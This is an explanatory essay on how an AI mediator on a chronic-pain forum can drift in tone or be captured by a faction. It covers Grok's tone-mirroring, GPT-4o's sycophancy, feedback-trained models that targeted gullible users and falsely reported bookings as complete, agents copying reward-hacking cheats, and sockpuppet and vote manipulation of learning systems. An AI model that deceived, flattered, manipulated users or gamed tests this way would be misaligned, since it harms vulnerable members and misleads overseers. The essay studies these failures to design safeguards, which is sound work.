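The definition suggests a test in which members see how the mediator used to reply and how it replies now, without being told which is which, and say which they prefer.

Suppose members of the pain forum slowly become blunter with one another, and the mediator does the same. In January, a member admits that she has skipped her physiotherapy exercises again, and the mediator replies, "That sounds like a rough week. What got in the way?" In September, it answers a similar post with "You know what happens when you skip them." Nobody has insulted anyone or given medical advice, so no reply has broken a rule. *Principles for AI-Assisted Social Influence and Their Application to Social Mediation* (Perera, Memory and colleagues, 2024) describes how rules such as "no personal attacks" miss shifts in a community's tone, and how a community can radicalise through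 exchanges that never break its explicit rules.

Software that scores posts for rudeness wouldn't settle this either. As Perera and colleagues note, insults can build camaraderie, and polite replies can play down justified outrage. Some people with chronic pain may be tired of gentle questions. So the organiser of the test has the January and current versions of the mediator answer the same 20 posts, shuffles each pair of replies, and lets members choose between them. If members mostly choose the current replies, the norm has changed and the mediator was right to follow it. If they mostly choose January's, the mediator has drifted. If they are divided, the forum needs a proper vote.

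The result depends on who is still there to choose. Suppose that in January, 30 of the 40 active members preferred gentle replies. By September, 15 of those 30 have left because of the tone, and 15 newcomers who like bluntness have joined. Now 25 of the 40 choose the blunt replies, although nobody has changed their mind. The organiser should therefore also ask quiet members and, where possible, people who have left.

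A harder problem arises when the same people do change their minds, and the AI system is part of the reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her. She ends up eating badly but content, and she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start. A before-and-after test that relied only on her final judgment would find no drift.

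Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Under one of the cautious standards, a system may act only in ways that the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to hold. In many settings, this rules out everything except doing nothing.

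A forum can adopt a weaker version. It saves the votes members cast in January on that month's replies, and keeps a change that nobody decided on only if it fits both those votes and members' present opinion. When the two conflict, the forum holds an open vote on the change and displays the old and new replies. This gives past opinion some extra weight, which will annoy members who are sure the forum has improved.

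### Matching the tone of the thread

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler, partly because of a seemingly harmless instruction to match the tone of a conversation.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software added old, discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. One told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The next morning, xAI's staff saw the results and tested the instructions to find which were responsible. They concluded that this one had made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly, so it reinforced any leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI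 switched Grok off on X.

Besides mirroring, xAI blamed a line telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another telling it to reply like a human and be engaging. This is the company's own account of its failure, but xAI could test the instructions one by one, which outsiders couldn't. The mirroring it describes would also work in a much milder setting. If a member of the pain forum snaps at someone and the mediator matches her tone, the thread then contains two curt messages for the mediator to match next time.

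The remedy is to rerun the forum's saved test cases, along with several sour threads, after every change. xAI did something similar afterwards. According to *groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the company's full statement, xAI deleted the added instructions and then simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies. The statement also describes extensive testing of both the model and its instructions before each release, but those tests didn't prevent an update to surrounding code from adding the old instructions. The forum therefore also has to rerun its tests when the software that assembles the instructions changes, and the tests have to use the complete text that the model receives.

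Running the model takes little effort, but reading the results takes more because each case needs several runs. With twenty cases and five replies each, a volunteer who spends half a minute per reply would need 50 minutes to read all 100. Another model could pick out the replies that differ most from the approved ones, though it would miss some. Saved cases also catch only the failures that somebody has thought of.

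The operator can also narrow the instruction so that the mediator matches the length and vocabulary of the thread's messages but never their hostility. It would then sound a little prim when the regulars tease one another, which seems a small loss.

In posts that nobody at xAI had wanted, Grok at one point called itself "MechaHitler", and the phrase became a meme. A week later, xAI reported that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the web and picked up the meme as evidence of what it was like (Willison, 2025). Willison also quotes xAI's fix, an instruction not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences.

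### Learning what people like to hear

A mediator can also drift because its operator rewards it for winning users' approval. In 2024, this was mostly a concern in laboratory research. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well at first in nearly all of their scenarios, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

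In another version of the therapy scenario, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. The researchers had made recognition fairly easy by writing signs of gullibility into those users' background descriptions. But people on a support forum also describe themselves, often in detail, which could give a mediator similar signs.

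On the pain forum, 2% of the membership is eight people. If harmful replies go only to them and they receive 2% of all replies, a random sample of 50 replies has a 36% chance of containing none of the harmful ones ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). The average approval score would look excellent. Anyone checking the mediator therefore has to look specifically at its replies to isolated or dependent members, which raises the awkward question of who may draw up a list of those members. Adding invented members with those traits to the test cases avoids the question but is somewhat less realistic.

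Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the problem became harder to see. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes left the trained model with subtler forms of manipulation.

OpenAI had a milder case with real users the following spring. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked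 beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

In OpenAI's usual checks, the update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and trial results were good. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

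The user trial showed which version people liked in the moment, but it couldn't show whether they would endorse a model that agreed with them more and more. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when the trial numbers are good, and announce even subtle updates.

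A community mediator can have this problem even if its model is never retrained. Suppose a member writes that she plans to stop going to her pain clinic. The reply "Good for you" gets six hearts, and the reply "Would you tell them before you stop?" gets none. If the operator regularly adds the best-liked replies to the stored examples, the mediator will gradually become more agreeable, though no single addition will look wrong.

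Comparing the mediator with its previous version is nearly useless for detecting such slow change, so the operator needs a dated baseline. This is a saved copy of the instructions and examples from a day when members approved the mediator's conduct, along with the name of the exact model version. Suppose the January mediator simply agrees with a risky plan in 5 of 100 test posts, and each monthly update adds two more. The increase from 5 to 7 in February could easily be chance. By the following January the count is 29, which is obviously different from the baseline's 5 but would still look normal next to December's 27.

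A baseline requires some storage and a second run of every test. It also becomes a burden when members vote to change the norm, because each approved change will show up as a departure. After such a vote, the operator should save a new baseline and keep the old one, so that several small approved changes don't hide a large unapproved one. OpenAI's testers suggest an easy addition, which is to run the comparison whenever any three members report that the mediator "feels off", even if the approval figures are fine.

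### Picking up conduct from other agents

The pressure described so far comes from people, but it could also come from other AI agents. The pain forum's operator might run one agent to welcome newcomers, one to summarise threads and one to calm disputes. If these agents shared a store of past replies, they could learn from one another.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how quickly this can happen. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the test and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which automatic checks had labelled accepted or rejected.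 Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

When the record included a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But labelling cheats as rejected did not stop the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents copy because they treat an accepted cheat as permission, and because they can learn a method that passes the test from any cheat they see, accepted or not.

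For a mediator, the greater worry is that examples give permission, since any language model can already be blunt or name a dose. Every agent in these experiments had the rule in its instructions, but a single approved example usually outweighed it. A forum that stores replies with a note such as "members liked this" labels them as accepted. If one liked reply tells a member to halve her tablets, the instruction about medicines may not stop the next agent from giving similar advice.

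The comparison has limits. In programming tasks, a faulty test can't be passed honestly, and nothing quite like that happens when an agent comforts someone. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The habit also didn't always last. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

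These results suggest some precautions. Each agent can start every thread with a fresh context, although it then loses anything useful from the last one. Objections also need to come early. When a cheat had no label, 20% of the other agents cheated after an honest agent's warning, but 82% did when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. So the operator could hold each reply for a week before it enters the shared store, and have a person check it against the instructions, however many hearts it has. Bad examples should move to an archive that agents cannot read, since a "rejected" label only partly protects against them. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing bad examples stops the spread, and removal deprives agents of examples of what to avoid. The weekly check is the most burdensome precaution, because it takes time from the same few volunteers.

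### Same instructions, different model

Operators replace the model behind a mediator from time to time, and may keep the instructions word for word. Vaid's experiments include a measure of how much can change when they do. Three OpenAI models received the same task and the same rule against cheating:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 9% cheated | 86% cheated |
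| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |

In a related experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

gpt-4.1 looks safer than gpt-5.6-terra when the record is clean, but considerably worse after one bad example. An operator who compared two models on single messages in an empty thread could therefore choose the wrong one. The test cases should include long threads that still contain bad examples and the mediator's earlier mistakes.

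The model can also change when the operator has done nothing. By the time of the sycophancy incident, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name and focused on personality and helpfulness. Where a provider offers dated versions, the operator can keep the mediator on one and move to the next only after running the test cases on both. Until the move, the forum misses any improvements, perhaps including safer answers about medicines. Providers also withdraw old versions eventually. The operator then still has the baseline's saved replies to old posts but can't see how it would answer new ones.

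Keeping the same model version would not have helped with Grok, because xAI's update changed the instructions, not the model. xAI published Grok's instructions, but Willison found that the published history did not include the line about offending people. To know what their mediator is acting on, members need a log of the exact text that reached the model, with members' private details removed.

### When the mediator changes the members

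All these comparisons treat the members' opinions as a fixed standard for judging the mediator. But members read its replies every day, and those replies may influence what they come to expect.

Suppose 52% of members would like the mediator to be brisk and 48% would like it to be gentle. The mediator always follows the majority, so every reply is brisk. Each week, opinion moves 5% of the way towards the mediator's conduct, meaning that one in twenty of those who still prefer gentle replies comes round. After $t$ weeks, the share in favour of briskness is

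$$x_t = 1 - 0.48 \times 0.95^t$$

If only 48% had favoured briskness and the majority had favoured gentleness, the same process would have led towards gentleness. A third mediator is brisk in 52% of its replies, matching the share of people who favour briskness, so it does not pull opinion in either direction.

| Week | Follows the majority, from 52% | Follows the majority, from 48% | Varies in proportion, from 52% |
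|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| 4 | 61% | 39% | 52% |
| 8 | 68% | 32% | 52% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% | 52% |

A four-point difference at the start grows to 66 points after 20 weeks. From the eighth week, the brisk manner would win a vote requiring a two-thirds majority. The mediator would have followed the majority throughout, and nobody would have tried to persuade anyone.

The 5% rate is an assumption, as no study has measured it for a forum mediator, and real members also influence one another. At 1% a week, support would reach only 61% after 20 weeks. Support would rise at any rate above zero, because a mediator that always follows the majority shows members only one of the two manners.

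Varying in proportion also has drawbacks. Members wouldn't know which manner to expect when they post. With only three bad-news threads a week, chance would also make the mediator brisker in some weeks than in others. Under the same 5% assumption, this alone would typically move support by about six points over 20 weeks. The approach suits only matters of style, since whether the mediator mentions urgent care shouldn't be left to chance. Letting each member choose a manner would avoid the unpredictability, but Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that personalising a model merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

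The mediator in this example influences people by accident, but a system that learns to maximise approval has an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a man called Bob, who at first dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they come will convert him. The example is deliberately crude, but the same calculation applies whenever people's later approval can outweigh an early loss. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to a group's combined preferences, though they leave that to others.

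### How lock-in happens

Qiu and colleagues study lock-in, a possible end of such a loop, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their mathematical model, each person repeatedly estimates an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and consults an AI system that has combined everyone's beliefs. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The system then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on.

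The outcome depends on trust. Let $N$ be the number of people plus the one AI system, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the system gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the system's, where 1 means as much as to their own. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

the group becomes certain of a false answer. Otherwise, it converges on the truth. With the pain forum's 40 active members and equal weights, the threshold is about 0.16. Members would need to trust the mediator only about a sixth as much as they trust themselves.

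This can apply to norms, even though they have no true value outside the group, because members can be wrong about one another's expectations, as the Oregon landlords were. A member who sees the mediator being brisk every day may conclude that most others want it that way. If the mediator then treats her acceptance as further evidence, everyone can come to believe in a majority that doesn't exist. The model leaves out a good deal, including conversation between members, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a larger group's opinion less.

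They also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents took positions on a debate from Reddit and consulted an "authority" that had read all their views. The agents converged near one extreme on each of four topics. However, they had instructions to trust the authority, so the simulations mainly illustrate the mechanism.

The evidence from real people is mixed. In a year of conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

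### Weakening the loop

The most obvious precaution is to exclude reactions to the mediator's own posts from the evidence about norms. If a member thanked the mediator for a brisk reply, for example, that would not count as a reason for more brisk replies. This would prevent the kind of mistake that Grok 4 made about its surname, but it has a serious drawback. Some norms suit members but not an AI system, and reactions to the mediator are the best evidence of what people will accept from it. As a compromise, those reactions could trigger a check, such as the comparison with the baseline, but not count towards a new norm.

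Exclusion also blocks only the mediator's direct influence. If members start to copy its brisk manner with one another, its influence will still appear in posts that look like independent evidence. Measuring that influence would require knowing how the forum would have developed without the mediator. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way, as a difference from how preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing, and they admit that this is hard to establish in practice. The operator could switch the mediator off for two weeks every few months and see whether members' own replies change. With three bad-news threads a week, each pause would provide six threads, enough to detect only a dramatic change, and people who relied on the mediator would have to do without it.

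The remaining remedy is periodic re-ratification, which extends the six-month review of new entries to every entry in the mediator's instructions. An entry expires unless members renew it. This removes rules that nobody wants any more, and it forces someone to look at the mediator's conduct even when nobody has complained. With 30 entries, members would have to consider five a month, and tired voters may approve whatever they are shown.

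Re-ratification can't undo lock-in by itself. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining a system on people's latest preferences. Once Bob believes in conspiracies, he will ask for more of them. Likewise, if the forum voted on briskness in week 20, 83% would support it. An early vote would be more informative, ideally before the mediator adopts the manner. Later votes should show members the dated baseline's replies alongside the current ones, because people who have read only brisk replies for five months may have forgotten the gentle ones. The organiser should also count newcomers' votes separately for their first few weeks, because they have had the least exposure to the mediator. If they prefer the gentle replies by a wide margin while everyone else prefers the brisk ones, the mediator may have helped to create the majority it is following. Newcomers may also not know the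 forum yet, so a difference in their votes is a reason to discuss the norm again before renewing it.

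## Capture: when a few members set the norm

Unlike drift, which nobody decides on, capture occurs when a subset of members controls the norm record and sets norms that the wider membership would not accept. A few people on the pain forum could do this by rewriting the mediator's instructions, or without meaning to, if the mediator learns from reactions and most of the reactions are theirs.

### Influence that is not capture

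A few members of any forum have more influence than the rest, and this is usually harmless. A moderator who drafts an instruction, puts it to a vote and accepts the result is leading the group. A retired nurse who writes the exception for urgent care has influence because she knows which symptoms are dangerous, and members can still reject her wording. Many reforms also begin when a minority persuades the majority.

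Persuasion is harder to tell from capture when both lead to the same outcome. Suppose four members want the mediator to stop telling people to "stay positive". They explain that the phrase makes their pain sound like their own fault, and they link to three threads in which somebody stopped posting after reading it. Most other members had not thought about this before. Two weeks later, their proposal passes by 24 votes to 6.

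Now suppose the four lose their first vote 19 to 8. They bring the proposal back every month, answer every objection at length, and suggest that anyone who disagrees has never been in real pain. The proposal passes 7 to 5 on the fifth vote.

The same sentence enters the mediator's instructions in both cases, so reading them can't reveal capture. The vote counts are more informative. In the second case, support fell from eight to seven while opposition fell from 19 to five, which suggests that the four outlasted their opponents without convincing them. The organiser could ask the members who stopped voting whether they accept the change, though some may say yes only because they are tired of the argument. If most accept it, the forum got an acceptable norm through a bad procedure. If most don't, the four have captured that part of the norm record, even though every vote followed the rules.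 Persistence alone doesn't prove capture, since reformers often lose several votes before others start to listen.

### Three counts of the same opinions

Suppose 9 of the 10 regulars and 30% of everyone else want the mediator to stop offering comfort after bad news. Regulars give half of all reactions, so if people's reactions follow their opinions, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of reactions will be in favor of the change. But only 18 of the 40 active members (9 regulars and 9 others) support it, which is 45%. Among all 400 members, 126 (9 regulars and 117 others) support it, which is 31.5%.

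| What the forum counts | Support for ending comfort | By simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 60% | Passes |
| Active members | 45% | Fails |
| All members | 31.5% | Fails |

A mediator that learned from hearts and thanks would therefore stop comforting people, although most active members, and more than two thirds of all members, don't want it to. A formal vote might not prevent this, because regulars are the most likely to see the ballot. If all ten regulars vote, nine of them in favour, and only ten other members vote, three of them in favour, the proposal wins by 12 to 8.

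None of the three counts is obviously right. The 360 quiet members include people who read the forum every night and people who have forgotten they joined. Active members have to live with the mediator's replies, which is a reason to give them more say. Reactions on this forum mostly show who is online, though they may also show how strongly people feel. The change would matter most to the next person who posts bad news, who may not have joined yet.

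The operator can at least check whether the result depends on a few people. Without the ten regulars, support falls from 60% of reactions to 30%. When leaving out ten people reverses the result, the mediator should ask the members before changing anything.

### How small a group can change a convention

A minority can also change what the majority does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

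In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population (21% at most), the new name failed, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using it at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the other participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, the name failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

Nine regulars are 22.5% of the forum's 40 active members, which falls between those two figures. But everyone in the experiment interacted equally often, whereas these nine people give 45% of the forum's reactions. Members therefore see the regulars' view far more often than they would if everyone reacted equally often. On the other hand, someone who needs comfort has a reason to resist that view, while the participants had no reason to prefer one name to another. Centola and colleagues stress that 25%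 is not a universal figure, and in their model the threshold also rises when people remember more of their past interactions.

In populations of language models, the threshold varies much more. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 or 48 copies of a model play a similar game with letters of the alphabet. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Each population leaned towards one letter as a group, even where single agents showed no preference at first. A few committed agents could move a group towards that letter, but moving it away took many more. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the letter they favoured less even without any committed agents.

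The experiment used old models playing a simple game, and a forum's mediator is usually a single system. Still, it suggests that a faction's size may matter less than whether the model already tends towards the norm the faction prefers. If a model tends towards practical advice, a handful of members could get several cooperating agents to stop offering comfort. The operator could test this by adding a few brisk replies to the agents' shared examples, then a few gentle ones, and seeing which spread more easily.

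Persistence also lowers the threshold. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates ordinary agents, which copy whatever has recently been most common among their neighbours, and a committed minority that never changes. Given enough time, the minority converted everyone in most settings. It had to be about 25% of the population if its members stayed in one place, but only about a tenth of that if they moved around even a little. A forum member who replies in every thread is roughly like an agent that moves around.

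The simulated agents have no values, give no reasons and punish nobody, so they cannot show whether real people would resist. But a minority of them can win without making any argument, because its members never give up their position and everyone else is willing to. This happened in the second vote on "stay positive".

### How a group of friends took over Croatian Wikipedia

Few volunteers want to do the work of governing a community, so those who do can accumulate power. Shaw and Hill (2014) found that most online peer-production projects, such as wikis, become oligarchic as a small group of early leaders consolidates its position. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) cite this finding in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, their study of why one such group took over Croatian Wikipedia.

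From at least 2011 until 2020, a few administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and gave it a far-right slant. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp". In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, published an assessment that described the takeover as "project capture". The group appeared to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to a passage quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

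Kharazian and colleagues interviewed editors, who described how the group kept control. Its members agreed on their positions in private chats and then presented them to everyone else as settled. The leading administrator got friends appointed as administrators and installed two checkusers, who can see technical data showing when several accounts belong to one person. The group used false accounts to rig elections. Administrators blocked critics, in one case citing a rule against hate speech after an editor had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Many other editors left because of the hostility, leaving fewer people to object.

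Serbian Wikipedia started in the same month, in a closely related language, and was an equally attractive target for nationalists. Yet it seems to have largely avoided a takeover. Kharazian and colleagues think it helped that Serbian Wikipedia opened positions of power to more people early on and wrote down how to remove an administrator. To vote in its elections, editors needed an account active for at least three months and a minimum number of recent edits, which made it harder to use false accounts. Interviewees also said that its editors were split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, so neither side could take over.

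This comparison covers two cases and relies on what participants remember. Serbian Wikipedia also had more active editors (318 a month on average, against 181), which may explain part of the difference. The comparison became harder to interpret on 30 March 2026, when the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of Serbian Wikipedia's administrators and most active editors from all its projects, as Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*. Serbian magazines had accused the site of nationalist and pro-government bias. But the bans don't establish that anyone had captured the site, because the Foundation gave no public reasons and an experienced editor said that the six had no apparent connection and included both supporters and opponents of the government.

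The Croatian case shows how capture can become self-sustaining. Once the group had driven out its critics, even an honest vote among the remaining editors would have favoured the group. This is another reason for the pain forum to include former members when it tests the mediator's conduct.

### Attacks from outside

Capturing an AI system can be much quicker than taking over an encyclopedia. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from conversations with young Americans. Users flooded it with racist and misogynistic messages, and within hours it was posting similar ones. Some were repetitions, because Tay would repeat a sentence on request. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Nine years later, Grok failed without an organised attack because its instructions were to match the tone of whatever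 thread it was in.

Votes can be as risky as messages. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's votes can lastingly change a model trained on user feedback. An operator should therefore not automatically retrain a mediator on the forum's votes.

Attackers can also pretend to be a crowd. Suppose a company wants the mediator to recommend its pain supplement, and sets up 20 accounts that each react as often as a regular. Those accounts would give half of the forum's reactions and make up a third of its 60 active accounts, but less than 5% of its 420 members. Language models make such accounts easier to run, because one program can give each account its own medical history, writing style and opinions. The accounts could post comforting replies for months before mentioning the supplement, and members would have little reason to suspect them.

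A clever attacker would also have the accounts disagree with one another most of the time, so that they seemed to come from different camps when they supported the same thing. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "synthetic consensus" and shows in simulations that it can work against Community Notes, a system on the social network X designed to look for agreement between opposing sides.

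### Votes, panels, quorums and identity checks

The simplest defence is one person, one vote. If the mediator uses reactions as evidence, it can count each member once per question, however many hearts they leave. On the question of comfort, this reduces support from 60% to 45%. It doesn't help when only the same few people vote, or when one person has several accounts.

A random panel deals with turnout by inviting people who wouldn't have come on their own. If the organiser draws 15 members at random from all 400 and everyone takes part, a majority of the panel will support ending comfort only about 6% of the time. This rises to 31% if the organiser draws from just the 40 active members. Small panels are quick to assemble but often go against the community's majority. A panel of three, like the jury in PolicyKit's example, will support ending comfort 23% of the time even if it is drawn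 from all 400 members.

Many of the 360 quiet members wouldn't reply to the invitation. If mainly those with strong views accept, the panel is no longer random. The organiser can replace a member who doesn't reply with another chosen at random, and should publish how many declined. Panel members also need to see some real threads and the main arguments, since many will hardly know the mediator.

A quorum, or minimum number of votes, has to be high to protect the forum from its ten regulars. Even 20 isn't enough. In the 12-to-8 vote, the regulars supported the change by 9 to 1, while the other members opposed it by 7 to 3. It would be better to require a minimum number of votes from other members and to report their result separately.

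Delays give people time to notice a proposal, so the mediator's two-week notice period would prevent a two-day burst of enthusiasm from changing anything. Delays do little against people who win by outlasting everyone else, because those people are willing to wait. A forum could bar a rejected proposal from returning for six months unless its supporters bring something new, but someone would have to decide what counts as new.

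All these defences assume that each account belongs to a different person. Proof of personhood is any check meant to establish this, such as verifying a phone number, inspecting an identity document or asking an existing member who has met the person. X requires anyone who rates Community Notes to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues estimate that maintaining such a number costs an attacker about $3 a month, so the supplement company could keep its 20 accounts for about $60 a month.

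Stricter checks would make attacks harder but would also exclude honest people. This is a serious problem on a forum where members describe their opioid use and may not want their doctor, employer or insurer to find out. The pain forum could let everyone post anonymously and require a check only for voting on the mediator's instructions. It could also follow Serbian Wikipedia's example and require three months of membership, which wouldn't require anyone to give their name. An attacker could still meet that requirement, but would have to plan three months ahead.

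### Bridging

Bridging counts support for a proposal only so far as it comes from people who usually disagree. Community Notes uses it to decide which notes X shows under misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then looks for numbers that best predict all the ratings:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

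The predicted rating is the sum of the overall mean $\mu$, a rater term $i_u$, a note term $i_n$, and the product of the rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$. The rater term is high for people who like most notes. The factors place raters and notes on a single scale of disagreement, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their factors is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note term measures the support that the rater's generosity and shared sympathies don't explain. X publishes a note if its note term is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

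The pain forum could rate proposals the same way. Suppose earlier votes have placed members who want a brisk mediator at +1 and members who want a comforting one at −1. The overall mean is 0.4, and everyone is equally generous, so the rater terms are zero.

| Proposal | Average rating, brisk camp | Average rating, comfort camp | Note term | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop offering comfort | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
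| Offer one sentence of comfort, and more only if the member wants it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

For the first proposal, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1.0 in the brisk camp and 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0 in the comfort camp, which matches the ratings. The note factor accounts for nearly all the support, and the note term, 0.10, is far below 0.40. In this simplified version, the size of each camp doesn't matter, so the regulars gain nothing by reacting more often. The second proposal passes because both camps find it acceptable.

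For norms, this comes close to what the definition of capture requires, because it measures what people outside the winning side would accept. But it doesn't settle a real conflict. A proposal that the mediator must always offer full comfort would get the same note term of 0.10, with a factor of −0.50. Both proposals would fail, and the mediator's behavior would not change.

The full algorithm also penalises large note terms, mainly to stop a note from succeeding on very little evidence. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. If $\bar{r}$ is the note term without the penalty and $k$ is the number of ratings, then

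$$i_n = \bar{r}\,\frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

The pain forum has 40 active members a week. With 40 ratings, the compromise on comfort would score only 0.37, and it would need 72 to reach 0.40. The forum could reduce the penalty, but then a few early votes might be enough to pass a proposal.

A small forum would also struggle to estimate the factors. By early 2025, Community Notes had about 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, while the pain forum might have votes on 20 proposals. A simpler version would count two groups' votes separately and require a majority in each. On comfort, the groups could be regulars and everyone else. The change would then fail because 70% of the second group opposes it.

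### How well Community Notes works

Bridging on X is selective and rather slow. X published about one in ten of the 857,256 notes that volunteers and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Published notes appear on average 26 hours after the original post, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. They still seem useful once they appear. Laprevotte cites studies in which they reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

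Most unpublished notes are still waiting for more ratings, and some of them may be good. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main algorithm and examined 529,847 waiting notes that met all its requirements except the one for the note term. A third of them would have passed without the penalty for having few ratings, which acts as a quorum. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, so people lose interest in many notes before they reach the quorum.

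Low publication rates may also discourage contributors. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of notes that X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The share of authors still active six months after their first note also fell, from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. People whose notes never appear are less likely to write more. Members of the pain forum might similarly stop making proposals if almost none passed.

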